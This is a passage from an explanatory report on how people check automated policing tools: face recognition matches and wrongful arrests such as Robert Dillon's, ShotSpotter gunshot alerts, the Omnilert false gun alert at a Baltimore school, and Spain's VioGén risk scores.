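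A real system's errors are likely to be harder to catch. Carragher and Hancock found that face pairs with scores close to the system's threshold also tended to be difficult for people, although the link was weak when the photographs showed different people. A reviewer is most useful when the software fails on faces that people find easy, and this correlation suggests that such failures are relatively uncommon.

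In the time-pressure experiment, Hua and colleagues found a similar shortfall. Participants were right 65.3% of the time alone and 78.9% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 92.3% of the time. Participants were less likely to be misled by the system's errors when they were confident in their first answer. When the system was wrong, they abandoned a correct answer 33% of the time if they had called it a guess, but only 6.7% of the time if they had been definite.

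### What trust adds and costs

In a 2024 follow-up to Carragher and Hancock's experiments, Hua and colleagues examined whether trust explains the shortfall. They found that people who trusted automation more did better with the system's help. The system was right 95% of the time, and its help raised the 160 participants' average accuracy from 82% to 91%. Fifteen of them judged every pair correctly.

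Participants who said they trusted the system corrected fewer of its errors. Each participant saw 40 pairs with the system's verdicts, two of which were wrong. The 130 people who had said they trusted the system corrected an average of 1.06 of the two errors, compared with 1.33 for the 30 who had not. Without a verdict, both groups got about 1.55 of two such pairs right. This comparison was exploratory, and the second group was small.

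Across all participants, the average person corrected about 1.1 of the system's two errors, or about 55%, but also overruled about 2.6 of its 38 correct verdicts. Together, the person and the system therefore made about 3.5 errors, compared with two for the system alone.

### When nearly every pair is a match

In most of these experiments, half of the pairs showed different people. But hardly any travellers use someone else's passport, and people are worse at finding things that are rare. In earlier research, participants missed about a quarter of the mismatched pairs when 50% of pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of them when only 10% were.

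Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, built a more realistic test from 160 pairs of male faces, 16 of them mismatches. Londoners judged each pair without help, then again with the output of a real system. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The system was right on every pair, and participants knew it had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests.

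Both groups improved by about the same amount, and nobody in either group reached 100%. The experiment shows that people overrule correct verdicts even when they have very good reason to accept them, but it cannot show whether people catch errors, because the system made none. Unlike the follow-up on trust, it found no link between participants' trust in AI and how much they improved, perhaps because the questions were about AI in general.

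Participants who saw only verdicts were more inclined to answer "match" than those who saw scores, and they caught fewer of the rare mismatches. This bias appeared even in their unaided first answers and was already strong in the first quarter of the test. Those who saw scores grew more confident when the score was far from the threshold and changed their minds less when it was close. But a third group, who never saw any computer output, was about as biased towards "match" as the verdict group was when unaided. The rarity of mismatches may therefore explain much of the bias, and seeing scores may have reduced it.

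This applies more to live face recognition than to a retrospective search. At the Metropolitan Police's recent rate, about one live alert in 200 is false, so an officer sees far fewer mismatches than Mueller and colleagues' participants did. In a retrospective search, a candidate list of eight different people contains at least seven wrong ones, and the danger is that the reviewer picks whichever of those looks most like the person sought.

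### Weak safeguard or useful aid?

The evidence clearly favours using an accurate face recognition system over having a police officer compare two photographs unaided. But having an average reviewer check the system's decisions makes the results less accurate than using the system alone.

Accuracy, though, gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, even though rejecting a true match may lose the police a lead and confirming a false one may help to jail an innocent person. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people leaned towards answering "different", so they rejected true matches more often than they accepted false ones. A police force might reasonably accept losing several leads to prevent one wrongful arrest. By that standard, a reviewer who corrects about half of the system's errors is worth having, but only as one check among several.

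Human reviewers can also add accuracy that these experiments partly waste. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which a weighted average of independent human and algorithmic judgements was more accurate than either alone. Reviewers who have already seen the system's verdict no longer judge independently, which is one argument for hiding it until they have recorded an answer.

The finding that people do worse than the system applies to single pairs of faces, where the system outputs its own match decision. With a candidate list, the software only ranks the faces, and somebody still has to decide whether the top one is the right person. White and colleagues' results are more relevant to that task, and more discouraging.

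### What untrained volunteers cannot show

Everyone who saw computer verdicts or scores in these face experiments was a volunteer from the general public. Trained examiners compare faces much better. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a test of face pairs in which students made errors more than 30% of the time and professional groups less than 10%. Nine of the 87 professionals had perfect scores. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (Noyes, 2025) reports that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams also outperformed untrained people when one face in each pair was masked.

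These tests measured skill at comparing faces, not whether an examiner would reject a false match that the software had ranked first. Greater skill should help, since the most confident participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment were the least likely to give up a correct answer. An examiner may also have weeks to study the images, and police can look for other evidence, such as an alibi. But examiners may face pressures that online volunteers do not, such as hoping to charge a suspect or having a supervisor waiting for a name.

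Studies of other specialists suggest that training may not remove the influence of a computer's ranking. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of automated fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on the top print and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was correct. In another experiment, misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as it affected students.

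Many of the people who run face searches are not examiners. According to a 2023 US Government Accountability Office report cited by Stewart and Kukucka, only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Untrained staff across seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

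## How do false face matches lead to wrongful arrests?

A false face match leads to a wrongful arrest only if people act on it. In a typical American case, an operator picks the wrong face from the software's candidate list, an investigator accepts it, a witness picks the same person out of a photo line-up, a judge signs a warrant, and other officers make the arrest. Any of these people could stop the mistake, but each tends to rely on the people before them.

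### From a poor image to a warrant

A false match often begins with the probe image, the picture of an unknown person that police submit for a search. Mugshots and driving licence photographs are taken from the front in good light, but a still from a shop's camera may show a face that is small, shadowed and turned to one side, so the software has less of the face to compare.

In Britain, police search the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. An operator checks the software's list of candidates and passes any match to the investigating officers. The operator knows how poor the image was, how many candidates the software returned and how close their scores were. An investigator who receives only a name and a score knows none of this, and may mistake one of many candidates for the software's only result.

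It is easy to misread a similarity score of 93% as a 93% chance that two photographs show the same person. Suppose a database holds 30 million people, and one innocent person in a million would score at least 93% against a particular blurred image. About 30 innocent people would reach that score. Even if the culprit is in the database and reaches it too, someone picked at random from this group has only a 1 in 31 chance, about 3%, of being the culprit.

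The investigator then looks for confirmation, often by showing photographs to a witness. If the witness picks the person the system matched, the investigator describes the evidence in a sworn statement. A judge uses that statement to decide whether there is probable cause, the reasonable grounds that US law requires for an arrest. If the investigator leaves out a fact that weakens the case, the judge is unlikely to notice.

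### Why a line-up built around a lookalike proves little

A photo line-up, also called a photo array, mixes the suspect's photograph with several "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent. A witness who remembers nothing and guesses has a one in six chance of picking the suspect from six photographs. But this assumes that an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do.

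A face search breaks that assumption because it selects people who look like the culprit. Police then choose fillers who look like the suspect, so the suspect will probably resemble the culprit more closely than any filler does. Robert Dillon sued in a federal court in Florida after a false match led to his arrest. His *First Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that the witness's choice in such a lineup "merely repeats" the software's error.

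Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that a witness picks the culprit out of a line-up 60% of the time, an innocent suspect whom police found in some other way 10% of the time, and an innocent lookalike 40% of the time. The strength of the identification as evidence depends on how much more often witnesses pick the guilty than the innocent:

- Suspect found in some other way: 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6
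- Suspect found by a face search: 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5

If there was a 10% chance beforehand that the police had the right man, the first identification raises it to 40%, but the second would raise it from 10% to only 14%. An officer who does not know the difference will be far too confident in the second.

A line-up of this kind still has some value, since a witness who rejects the suspect gives police a reason to look elsewhere. But two pieces of evidence support each other much less if the same thing could make both wrong, and a strong resemblance could mislead the software, the witness and an officer who compares the two photographs. A phone's location or a bank record does not depend on what the suspect looks like.

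According to Dillon's complaint, a witness picked the lookalike from a photo line-up in more than half of the 15 known US wrongful arrests that followed false face matches. Detroit and Indiana now forbid police to arrest someone based solely on a face search followed by a photo line-up.

### Robert Dillon and the 93% match

Dillon is a 52-year-old commercial crabber who lives in Fort Myers, Florida, more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach. The following account comes from *First Amended Complaint*, which gives his side of a case the court has not yet decided.

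Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and the man left. The next morning, a police officer viewed the surveillance footage and took two phone photographs, apparently of the screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The restaurant's manager later told the investigating officer that the man was a regular customer whom she had seen several times.

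The investigating officer searched booking photographs and the county's sex offender register without success, then sent images of the man to nearby agencies. On 15 December, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied. According to the officer's notes, the sergeant had used a facial recognition program and found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

The officer called Dillon that afternoon. Dillon says he told the officer that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He recalls the officer saying, "I'm convinced it's you." Dillon then phoned his local police and the Jacksonville Beach police, and both told him the call sounded like a hoax or a scam.

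In January 2024, another officer showed the manager six photographs. She picked Dillon's and wrote that she was 100% sure. More than two months had passed since the incident, and she had been too busy that night to hear everything the man said to the girl. Nobody showed the girl the photographs. Two days later, an analyst checked number plate camera records for Dillon's two vehicles. The cameras had not recorded either vehicle in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

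The file then has no entries until 31 July, when the officer applied for a warrant. A judge signed it the next day. On 26 August, a deputy from Dillon's own county arrested him at home in front of his wife, who said Dillon had never been there. The deputy replied that the investigation was "all Jacksonville" and not his own office's. Dillon spent the night in custody, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest.

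| Evidence that could have cleared Dillon | What the police did with it, according to Dillon |
|---|---|
| The manager's statement that the man was a regular | Left it out of the warrant application |
| The search for Dillon's vehicles | Obtained it, then left it out |
| Dillon's denial and his description of his scar | Did not record the call, and left it out |
| Footage of the regular customer's earlier visits | Never looked for it |
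| Records of the man's order, probably placed by phone or online | Never asked McDonald's for them |
| Dillon's phone location and financial records | Never asked for them |

Checking most of this evidence takes no skill at comparing faces. The manager's statement that the man was a regular is the most striking, because the police relied on her to identify Dillon. If she was right, the man was very unlikely to live 300 miles away. The vehicle search is weaker evidence, since cameras miss cars and Dillon could have travelled in someone else's.

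### What the lawsuit has not settled

Some of Dillon's allegations quote police notes, the warrant application or body camera footage. Others are made on "information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they think are true but cannot yet prove. This second group includes the allegations that the sergeant searched photographs of a screen, sent the result without a warning about its limits, and had no colleague review it.

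It is unclear which software produced the match. Dillon's original *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, identified it as FACES, a database run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. The amended complaint, filed in July, does not identify the software and drops the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant.

It is also unclear how much over-reliance contributed to the failure. Following the system despite seeing contrary evidence is the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. But Dillon alleges that the officer knowingly or recklessly kept that evidence from the judge. If so, this was also misconduct, and a clearer warning on the search result might not have prevented it.

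In their replies, the police agencies placed the responsibility on others. Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to go ahead with a warrant belonged solely to the State Attorney's Office. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office ran the search, said he would probably kick out anyone who came to him with only a facial recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas sheriff's office said the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to find probable cause from a facial recognition result alone.

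Jacksonville Beach police already had a written policy that called results from FACES "strictly investigative leads". The policy required the agency to make its own identification before acting, but did not say what evidence would be enough. An officer could have concluded that a photo line-up met the requirement.

### Different checks, same result

Christopher Gatlin was arrested after a witness with an unreliable memory identified him. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that police in the St. Louis area, who were investigating an assault, had run a facial recognition search on a blurred image of a man whose hood and mask hid part of his face. The assault had left the victim with a brain injury and almost no memory of the attack, but he picked Gatlin out of a photo line-up. Police arrested Gatlin in August 2021, and it took him more than two years to clear his name.

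New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a false facial recognition match, though they could have ruled him out by checking his height. A woman had reported that a man exposed himself to her. According to The New York Times, Williams was about eight inches taller than the man she described, and his phone's location records put him miles away. The police department replied that it never makes an arrest on facial recognition alone. That was true in this case, because the woman had also picked Williams out of a photo line-up.

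In January 2026, British police arrested Alvi Choudhury at home in Southampton over a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, told The Guardian that officers had made their own visual assessment after the software's match. The face-matching experiments give little reason to trust that check by itself, especially when the person checking already knows the software's result.

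A second police force may add no check, because officers who carry out another force's warrant do not normally investigate the case again. Dillon's wife found this when she protested to the deputy. Police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps in July 2025 at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota, who were investigating a fraud, and she spent more than five months in jail.

*First Amended Complaint* describes other failures. In New Jersey in 2019, police arrested Nijeer Parks after an officer confirmed the match by eye, although they could have verified his alibi. He spent ten days in jail. In Jacksonville in 2015, the software gave Willie Allen Lynch a low score, but an analyst still sent officers his photograph and criminal history and said he was the likely culprit. Lynch maintained that the match was false but could not obtain enough information about the search to challenge it.

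The complaint calls the pattern in these cases "materially identical" to Dillon's, which helps his argument that the police had fair warning. The list includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often investigators check a match, find an alibi and drop the case.

### What inspectors found

In November 2026, HMICFRS, the inspectorate for police in England and Wales, published a report on retrospective face recognition. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports that UK police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to 31 March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The figure covers all searches, not a sample that the inspectors checked for errors.

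Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectors' main findings. Some investigators did not know that results were "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they had to make further enquiries before acting. Others did not always make enough enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action. Users also searched with blurred images and images containing several faces.

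The findings refer only to "some investigators", so we can't tell from them what share of false matches the police caught. But inappropriate action could affect many people even if it is rare. About 216,000 searches returned a possible match, so if one in a thousand of them led to inappropriate action, that would be about 216 cases a year.

The inspectors' finding about what investigators knew also points to a problem other than complacency. An officer may believe that a match is evidence because nobody explained what the result meant, rather than because years of correct results have made the officer careless. Training could correct that misunderstanding.

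Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that the police were committed to using the technology responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities". Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called the finding that officers treat results as evidence "alarming", and said that police were not logging their searches. Without a log, a wrongly suspected person may never learn that they became a suspect because of a face search.

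Other official reviews have found similar weaknesses. New York City's Department of Investigation reported in November 2026 that police had run searches without the supervisor's check and had gaps in training and records. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, audited five police forces and found that they complied less well with data protection law in retrospective searches than in live face recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

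A review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner suggests that many possible matches may not give police a useful lead. It found evidence of 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or about 2%. This is far below the 74% of UK searches that returned a possible match, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the Scottish one counts only results that gave police a lead or verified an image. It also covers searches of two databases, including one of child abuse images.

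### Counting wrongful arrests

Some sources list nine US wrongful arrests, while Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* lists 15. Much of the difference could come from when each list was compiled. Besides Dillon and Lynch, the complaint names eight people whose arrests became public by the end of 2025 and five whose arrests became public between January and June 2026.

The count also depends on how a case is defined. Lynch always said that he was the wrong man, but a stricter count might leave him out because his complaint about the match is not the same as a prosecutor dropping the charges. A broader count might include people whom police questioned or publicly named but did not arrest.

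The true number is unknown and probably higher. Arrests can take years to become public. Police arrested Gatlin in August 2021, and the press first reported it in January 2025. The June 2021 arrest of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman wanted in Maryland, became public only in April 2026. Several people on the list became known because they sued, which requires money, a lawyer and knowing that police ran a face search. If police record only a witness's identification as the reason for the arrest, the defendant may never learn of the search. Innocent people who plead guilty to get out of jail would also be hard to find.

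There is also no basis for assuming that most searches end in a wrongful arrest. According to Dillon's original complaint, FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month. Fifteen known cases are few by comparison, but nobody can calculate a rate of wrongful arrest without knowing how many arrests followed searches and how many of those were mistakes.

### What police say the technology has solved

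The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) states that facial recognition helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. A government factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), adds that retrospective searches can help identify missing and dead people. A search may provide the only lead when a camera has recorded someone no witness can name.

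The claim about thousands of criminals is difficult to weigh against the wrongful arrests because it does not separate retrospective searches from live cameras, and some of those people would have been caught anyway. But witnesses also picked innocent people out of line-ups before police had this software. A fair test would compare investigations that used a face search with similar ones that did not, and count both the crimes solved and the innocent people arrested.

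The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers police face recognition too dangerous even if it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). At least twenty US jurisdictions have banned police from using it, according to Dillon's complaint.

### Unequal error rates and the failure to check

Face recognition algorithms make more false matches for some groups than for others. According to research covered by the Federation of American Scientists and cited by CaraComp, the system that performed best as of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 about 358 times as often as Eastern European men between 35 and 50. That ratio compares two extremes and does not measure how common the errors are. If the rate for the men were one in a million, the rate for the women would be about one in 2,800.

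HMICFRS found that the algorithm British police use for retrospective searches is also more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had learned of the problem only a year before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

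An algorithm that produces false matches more often for one group causes a different kind of harm from poor police checks of its matches. For example, suppose police run 10,000 searches for suspects from each of two groups. The algorithm produces a false match in 1% of searches for Group A and 4% for Group B, and police act on every false match they fail to catch.

| | Group A: wrongful actions | Group B: wrongful actions |
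|---|---|---|
| Police catch 90% of false matches | 10 | 40 |
| Police catch 99% of false matches | 1 | 4 |
| Police catch 90%, and the algorithm's error rate is 1% for both groups | 10 | 10 |

Better checking prevents most of the harm, but people in Group B remain four times as likely to suffer it. Correcting the algorithm removes the inequality but still leaves 20 people facing wrongful action. The example assumes that police catch the same share of errors in both groups. That may be too optimistic, because people usually find faces of another ethnicity harder to match.

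The risk of a false match also depends on whose photographs are in the database. The inspectors found that police had kept custody images they should have deleted, and each one adds a person whom a future search could wrongly match. A group with more photographs in the database is at greater risk of false matches even if the algorithm treats every face equally.

In December 2025, British police leaders said they were confident that training and established procedures protected the public from the algorithm's bias. That protection depends on investigators knowing that a match is only a lead, and inspectors later found that some did not. A wrongful arrest can also happen without a biased algorithm. The man in the McDonald's footage was white, and the British software makes fewer false matches for white people. The officer in Florida also had a number plate search, a denial and a witness's statement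 that all pointed away from Dillon.

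## What happens when automated alerts and risk scores direct the police?

Officers who receive an automated alert didn't request it and may have only seconds to decide how to respond, while an investigator who runs a face search may have weeks to check the result. The alert also affects what officers expect to find, so those who go to a street because a system detected gunfire are likely to see the people standing there as possible gunmen.

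A low risk score gives officers a reason to do less. If the score is wrong, the error may go unnoticed until the person at risk gets hurt.

### Face alerts in the street

Live face recognition gives police a good chance to correct a mistake. POST explains that officers near the camera receive a possible match and decide what to do. They can compare the watchlist photograph with the person in front of them and ask for proof of identity, so they can discover within minutes the kind of error that took Robert Dillon months to undo.

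The Metropolitan Police counted 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts as true in an annual report covering September 2024 to September 2025. A true alert means only that the passer-by was the person on the watchlist. The 962 arrests were just under half the number of true alerts, and Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* objects that police did not want to arrest most of the people flagged. Some stops without an arrest may still have had a purpose. Government Technology's *LFR leading to arrests in London* notes that the cameras also find sex offenders and stalkers who are breaching court conditions. Police may stop someone to check for a breach and find none.

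Most of the arrests depended on decisions made before the alert. According to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*, 549 of the people arrested were wanted by the courts and 347 by the force itself. The officer on the street mainly had to confirm the person's identity. By contrast, police suspected Dillon only because of the face match, so the good record of live alerts offers little reassurance to people in his position.

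The ten false alerts are the only direct evidence of whether officers catch the system's errors. None led to an arrest. The BBC reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people, and Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* adds that they spoke briefly to the other six. If officers let the four pass because they saw that the alerts were wrong, they caught 40% of the errors before a stop and the rest before an arrest, but ten cases are too few for a reliable rate.

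Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. Whether this suggests the system is biased depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If the software were equally likely to flag anyone wrongly, at least eight of the ten false alerts would fall on black people by chance about 1% of the time if 40% of those scanned were black, and about 17% of the time if 60% were.

The OECD's *London Police's AI Facial Recognition Leads to 173 Arrests, Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026) gives a roughly similar later figure of one reported misidentification in 470,000 scans over six months in Croydon, south London. The government plans to buy 40 more camera vans and extend the technology to every regional force in England and Wales. At ten false alerts for every three million faces, a national programme that scanned 100 million faces a year would produce about 330 false alerts annually.

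### Face alerts in shops

Shop staff act on similar alerts with less training than police and fewer ways to check a person's identity. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of shops, and that employees acting on false alerts had followed customers, searched them or ordered them to leave. In one case, the agency said, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

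Staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London made a different mistake in early 2026. After an alert about another customer, they approached the wrong man and told him to leave. The alert would still count as correct in the software's accuracy figure, because the staff, not the software, misidentified him.

### What gunshot alerts lead to

Gunshot detectors are much harder to judge, because officers often arrive to find nobody there. ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking, uses a network of acoustic sensors. An algorithm picks out noises that resemble gunshots, and the system estimates where each noise came from by comparing when and from what direction it reached several sensors. A SoundThinking employee then listens to the recording and decides whether it was gunfire. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (June 2024), this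 review is designed to take less than a minute, and employees dismiss most of the noises.

In Chicago, dispatchers gave each ShotSpotter alert the priority of a gun crime in progress. Police orders warned the responding officers that one or more offenders might still be there. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9%.

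The New York audit separated alerts that officers found to be false from those they could not confirm. These are the figures for June 2023:

| What officers concluded | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

In the other months the auditors sampled, officers confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts. Some of the unconfirmed alerts may still have been correct. In June, officers found that 47 alerts were wrong and could not tell whether another 771 were right, so the share of false alerts that month could have been anywhere from 5% to 87%.

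SoundThinking counts nearly all uncertain alerts as real gunfire. In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, the company argues that an alert is digital evidence that somebody fired a gun. That argument is circular when the question is whether the alerts are right. The company's better argument is that police can miss evidence of real gunfire, because the shooter can leave before they arrive and they may not find the cartridge cases in the dark. New York's police add that detectives may confirm a shooting later, but the department does not record when this happens.

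Research cited by the Chicago inspectors used ShotSpotter data and found that residents of Washington, DC, called 911 about only 12.4% of shootings. The finding seems to support SoundThinking because it suggests that many shootings go unreported, but if some of the alerts counted as shootings were fireworks, residents reported a larger share of the real ones. A better test would ask the company's reviewers to classify recordings that the testers already knew were gunfire or fireworks.

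### A contract that counts only misses

New York's contract with the company made it less costly to send a false alert than to miss a shooting. It measured performance with this formula:

performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings not detected + shootings dismissed as other noises)

The formula counts every alert sent as a success, including false ones. In Manhattan in January 2022, the company sent 102 alerts and missed 20 shootings, so its score was 102 ÷ 122, or 84%, below the target of 90%. If it had also sent 78 false alerts about fireworks, its score would have been 180 ÷ 200, or 90%.

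The formula also affects human review. The company's score falls when a reviewer dismisses a real gunshot, but rises slightly when a reviewer passes on a firework as gunfire. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* says the contract gave the company a significant incentive to over-report. The Comptroller refused to register an extension, which he said would also break the city's procurement rules.

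New York's police say the technology should not be judged by confirmed shootings, and point to faster help for victims. The auditors found that officers reached the scene of an alert in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, 1 minute 38 seconds faster than after an emergency call about outdoor gunfire, which could matter to a wounded person. But officers also spent about 427 hours in June 2023 investigating alerts that they did not confirm. The Chicago inspectors cite a study of 68 large US counties, which found that the technology had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests.

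### When the number of alerts becomes a reason for suspicion

Alerts can influence officers even when they are not responding to one. The Chicago inspectors read 72 reports of police stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not share a reference number with any alert. In ten, officers cited frequent alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for how they conducted it. Only one of those ten stops led to an arrest.

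In one report, a man crossing the street swore at officers and gave them the middle finger. They saw a heavy object in his pocket and wrote that, because of the many alerts and gang activity nearby, they reasonably believed it might be a gun. They patted him down and found no weapon.

An officer who finds nothing at the scene can discount that alert, but it still counts towards the area's total, which may be all the next officer knows. In Chicago, about nine alerts in ten led to no recorded evidence of a gun crime, so a neighbourhood's reputation could rest mostly on unconfirmed alerts. The sample is small, and the inspectors warn against generalising from individual cases, but it shows that some officers reasoned this way.

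### The false gun alert at Kenwood High School

In Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers cancelled a false alert within about two minutes, but armed police still came. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating a bag of crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The school district used Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for guns.

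Under the district's protocol, trained safety staff review each alert and call the police only if they validate it. Other staff receive the alerts and cancellations for information. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sent the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a safe schools facilitator with the police reviewed it and cancelled it |
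| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty crisp bag.

The state's inspector general for education investigated how the cancelled alert reached the police. According to The Baltimore Banner, 15 people received the alert, 10 of them in the police department. The principal opened the text message on a phone, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

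The principal looked before accepting the alert, but the message had already suggested a gun. People who know a system's answer may need less evidence to agree with it, as Howard and colleagues found with faces. The alert also became more definite as people passed it on. Safety staff had seen an object that might be a gun and decided it was no threat, but the officers who drove to the school expected a person with a weapon.

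It would have helped to know that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts staff had received since 2023 had required a call to the police. The district described training for administrators but supplied no attendance records, so the inspector general could not verify that they had received it. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the finding that the schools lose control over an alert once the police are involved.

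### What the students dispute

Four current and former students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports their allegation that the software identified the bag as a gun with 90% confidence, and that the company's own reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it. If so, the company's reviewers missed an error that another group of reviewers caught. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges officials had no protocols to protect students against false alerts. The district did have a written protocol, so the argument may depend on whether it was adequate and whether staff knew about it. No court has yet tested these claims.

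The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed. Both statements can be true if the design relies on people to reject doubtful images. The inspector general said the position of Allen's hand had triggered the alert, while a company spokesperson had blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and movement and does not consider race. This explains the design but does not measure the results, and software can make more mistakes about one group even if race is not an input. Allen's grandfather, who does not accept the finding, also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which no test of the software could answer.

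The district accepted the inspector general's recommendations to review how many people receive alerts and to train school executives and police twice a year. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* says the students are asking the court to go further and bar the system until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. One such procedure would be to send the principal only alerts that safety staff had validated. The principal at Kenwood would then have had nothing to report, but the procedure would add a delay of a minute or two when the gun was real.

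### When a low score leaves a victim with less protection

Spain's VioGén system shows how a score can produce omission errors. Since 2007, Spanish police have used it to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. As of 2024, an officer filled in a form of 35 questions, and the program added up the answers using fixed weights:

score = (weight 1 × answer 1) + (weight 2 × answer 2) + …

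The result placed the woman at one of five levels, from negligible to extreme. According to reframe[Tech], a German project on the public use of algorithms, the officer then chose from the protection measures assigned to that level, and police later met the woman again to fill in a second form. Police held these meetings less often at lower levels, so a woman whose score was too low had less protection, and officers had fewer chances to discover the mistake.

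Officers could raise the level by hand, but they kept the program's result in about 95% of cases. reframe[Tech] traces that figure to a 2014 study, and officials were still citing it ten years later. An override rate, here about 5%, cannot show whether officers changed the right cases.

### What the deaths can and cannot show

Current or former partners had killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment, according to government figures in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The article describes a New York Times investigation that looked at a judicial review of 98 of the killings. In 55 of them, or 56%, VioGén had scored the woman's risk of further abuse as negligible or low. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a case in which a woman with a higher score was also killed.

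A useful score could produce the 56% figure, so the figure doesn't prove that the score is useless. Suppose police assess 100,000 women and rate 90,000 of them as negligible or low risk.

- Lower levels: 90,000 women × 1 killing in 10,000 = 9 deaths
- Higher levels: 10,000 women × 7 killings in 10,000 = 7 deaths

Women at the higher levels are seven times as likely to die as those at the lower levels, but nine of the 16 deaths (56%) are at the lower levels because far more women are there. If police protect the women with high scores and this saves lives, the score will also look less accurate than it was.

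Repeat violence is common enough to give better evidence. Spain's Interior Ministry says about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. Spanish researchers estimate that violence recurs within a year in about 15% of all reported cases. The figures may not cover the same period, but if they are comparable, a woman told by police that she was at low risk faced nearly the average risk of further violence.

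A killing after a low score also doesn't prove over-reliance. If the woman was too frightened to mention a threat, the officer might have misjudged the case even without the program. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few police staff had been educated about gender-based violence and that some followed the program blindly. Some victims' organisations reject low scores altogether, because an abuser may treat a report to the police as a challenge.

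### The case for VioGén

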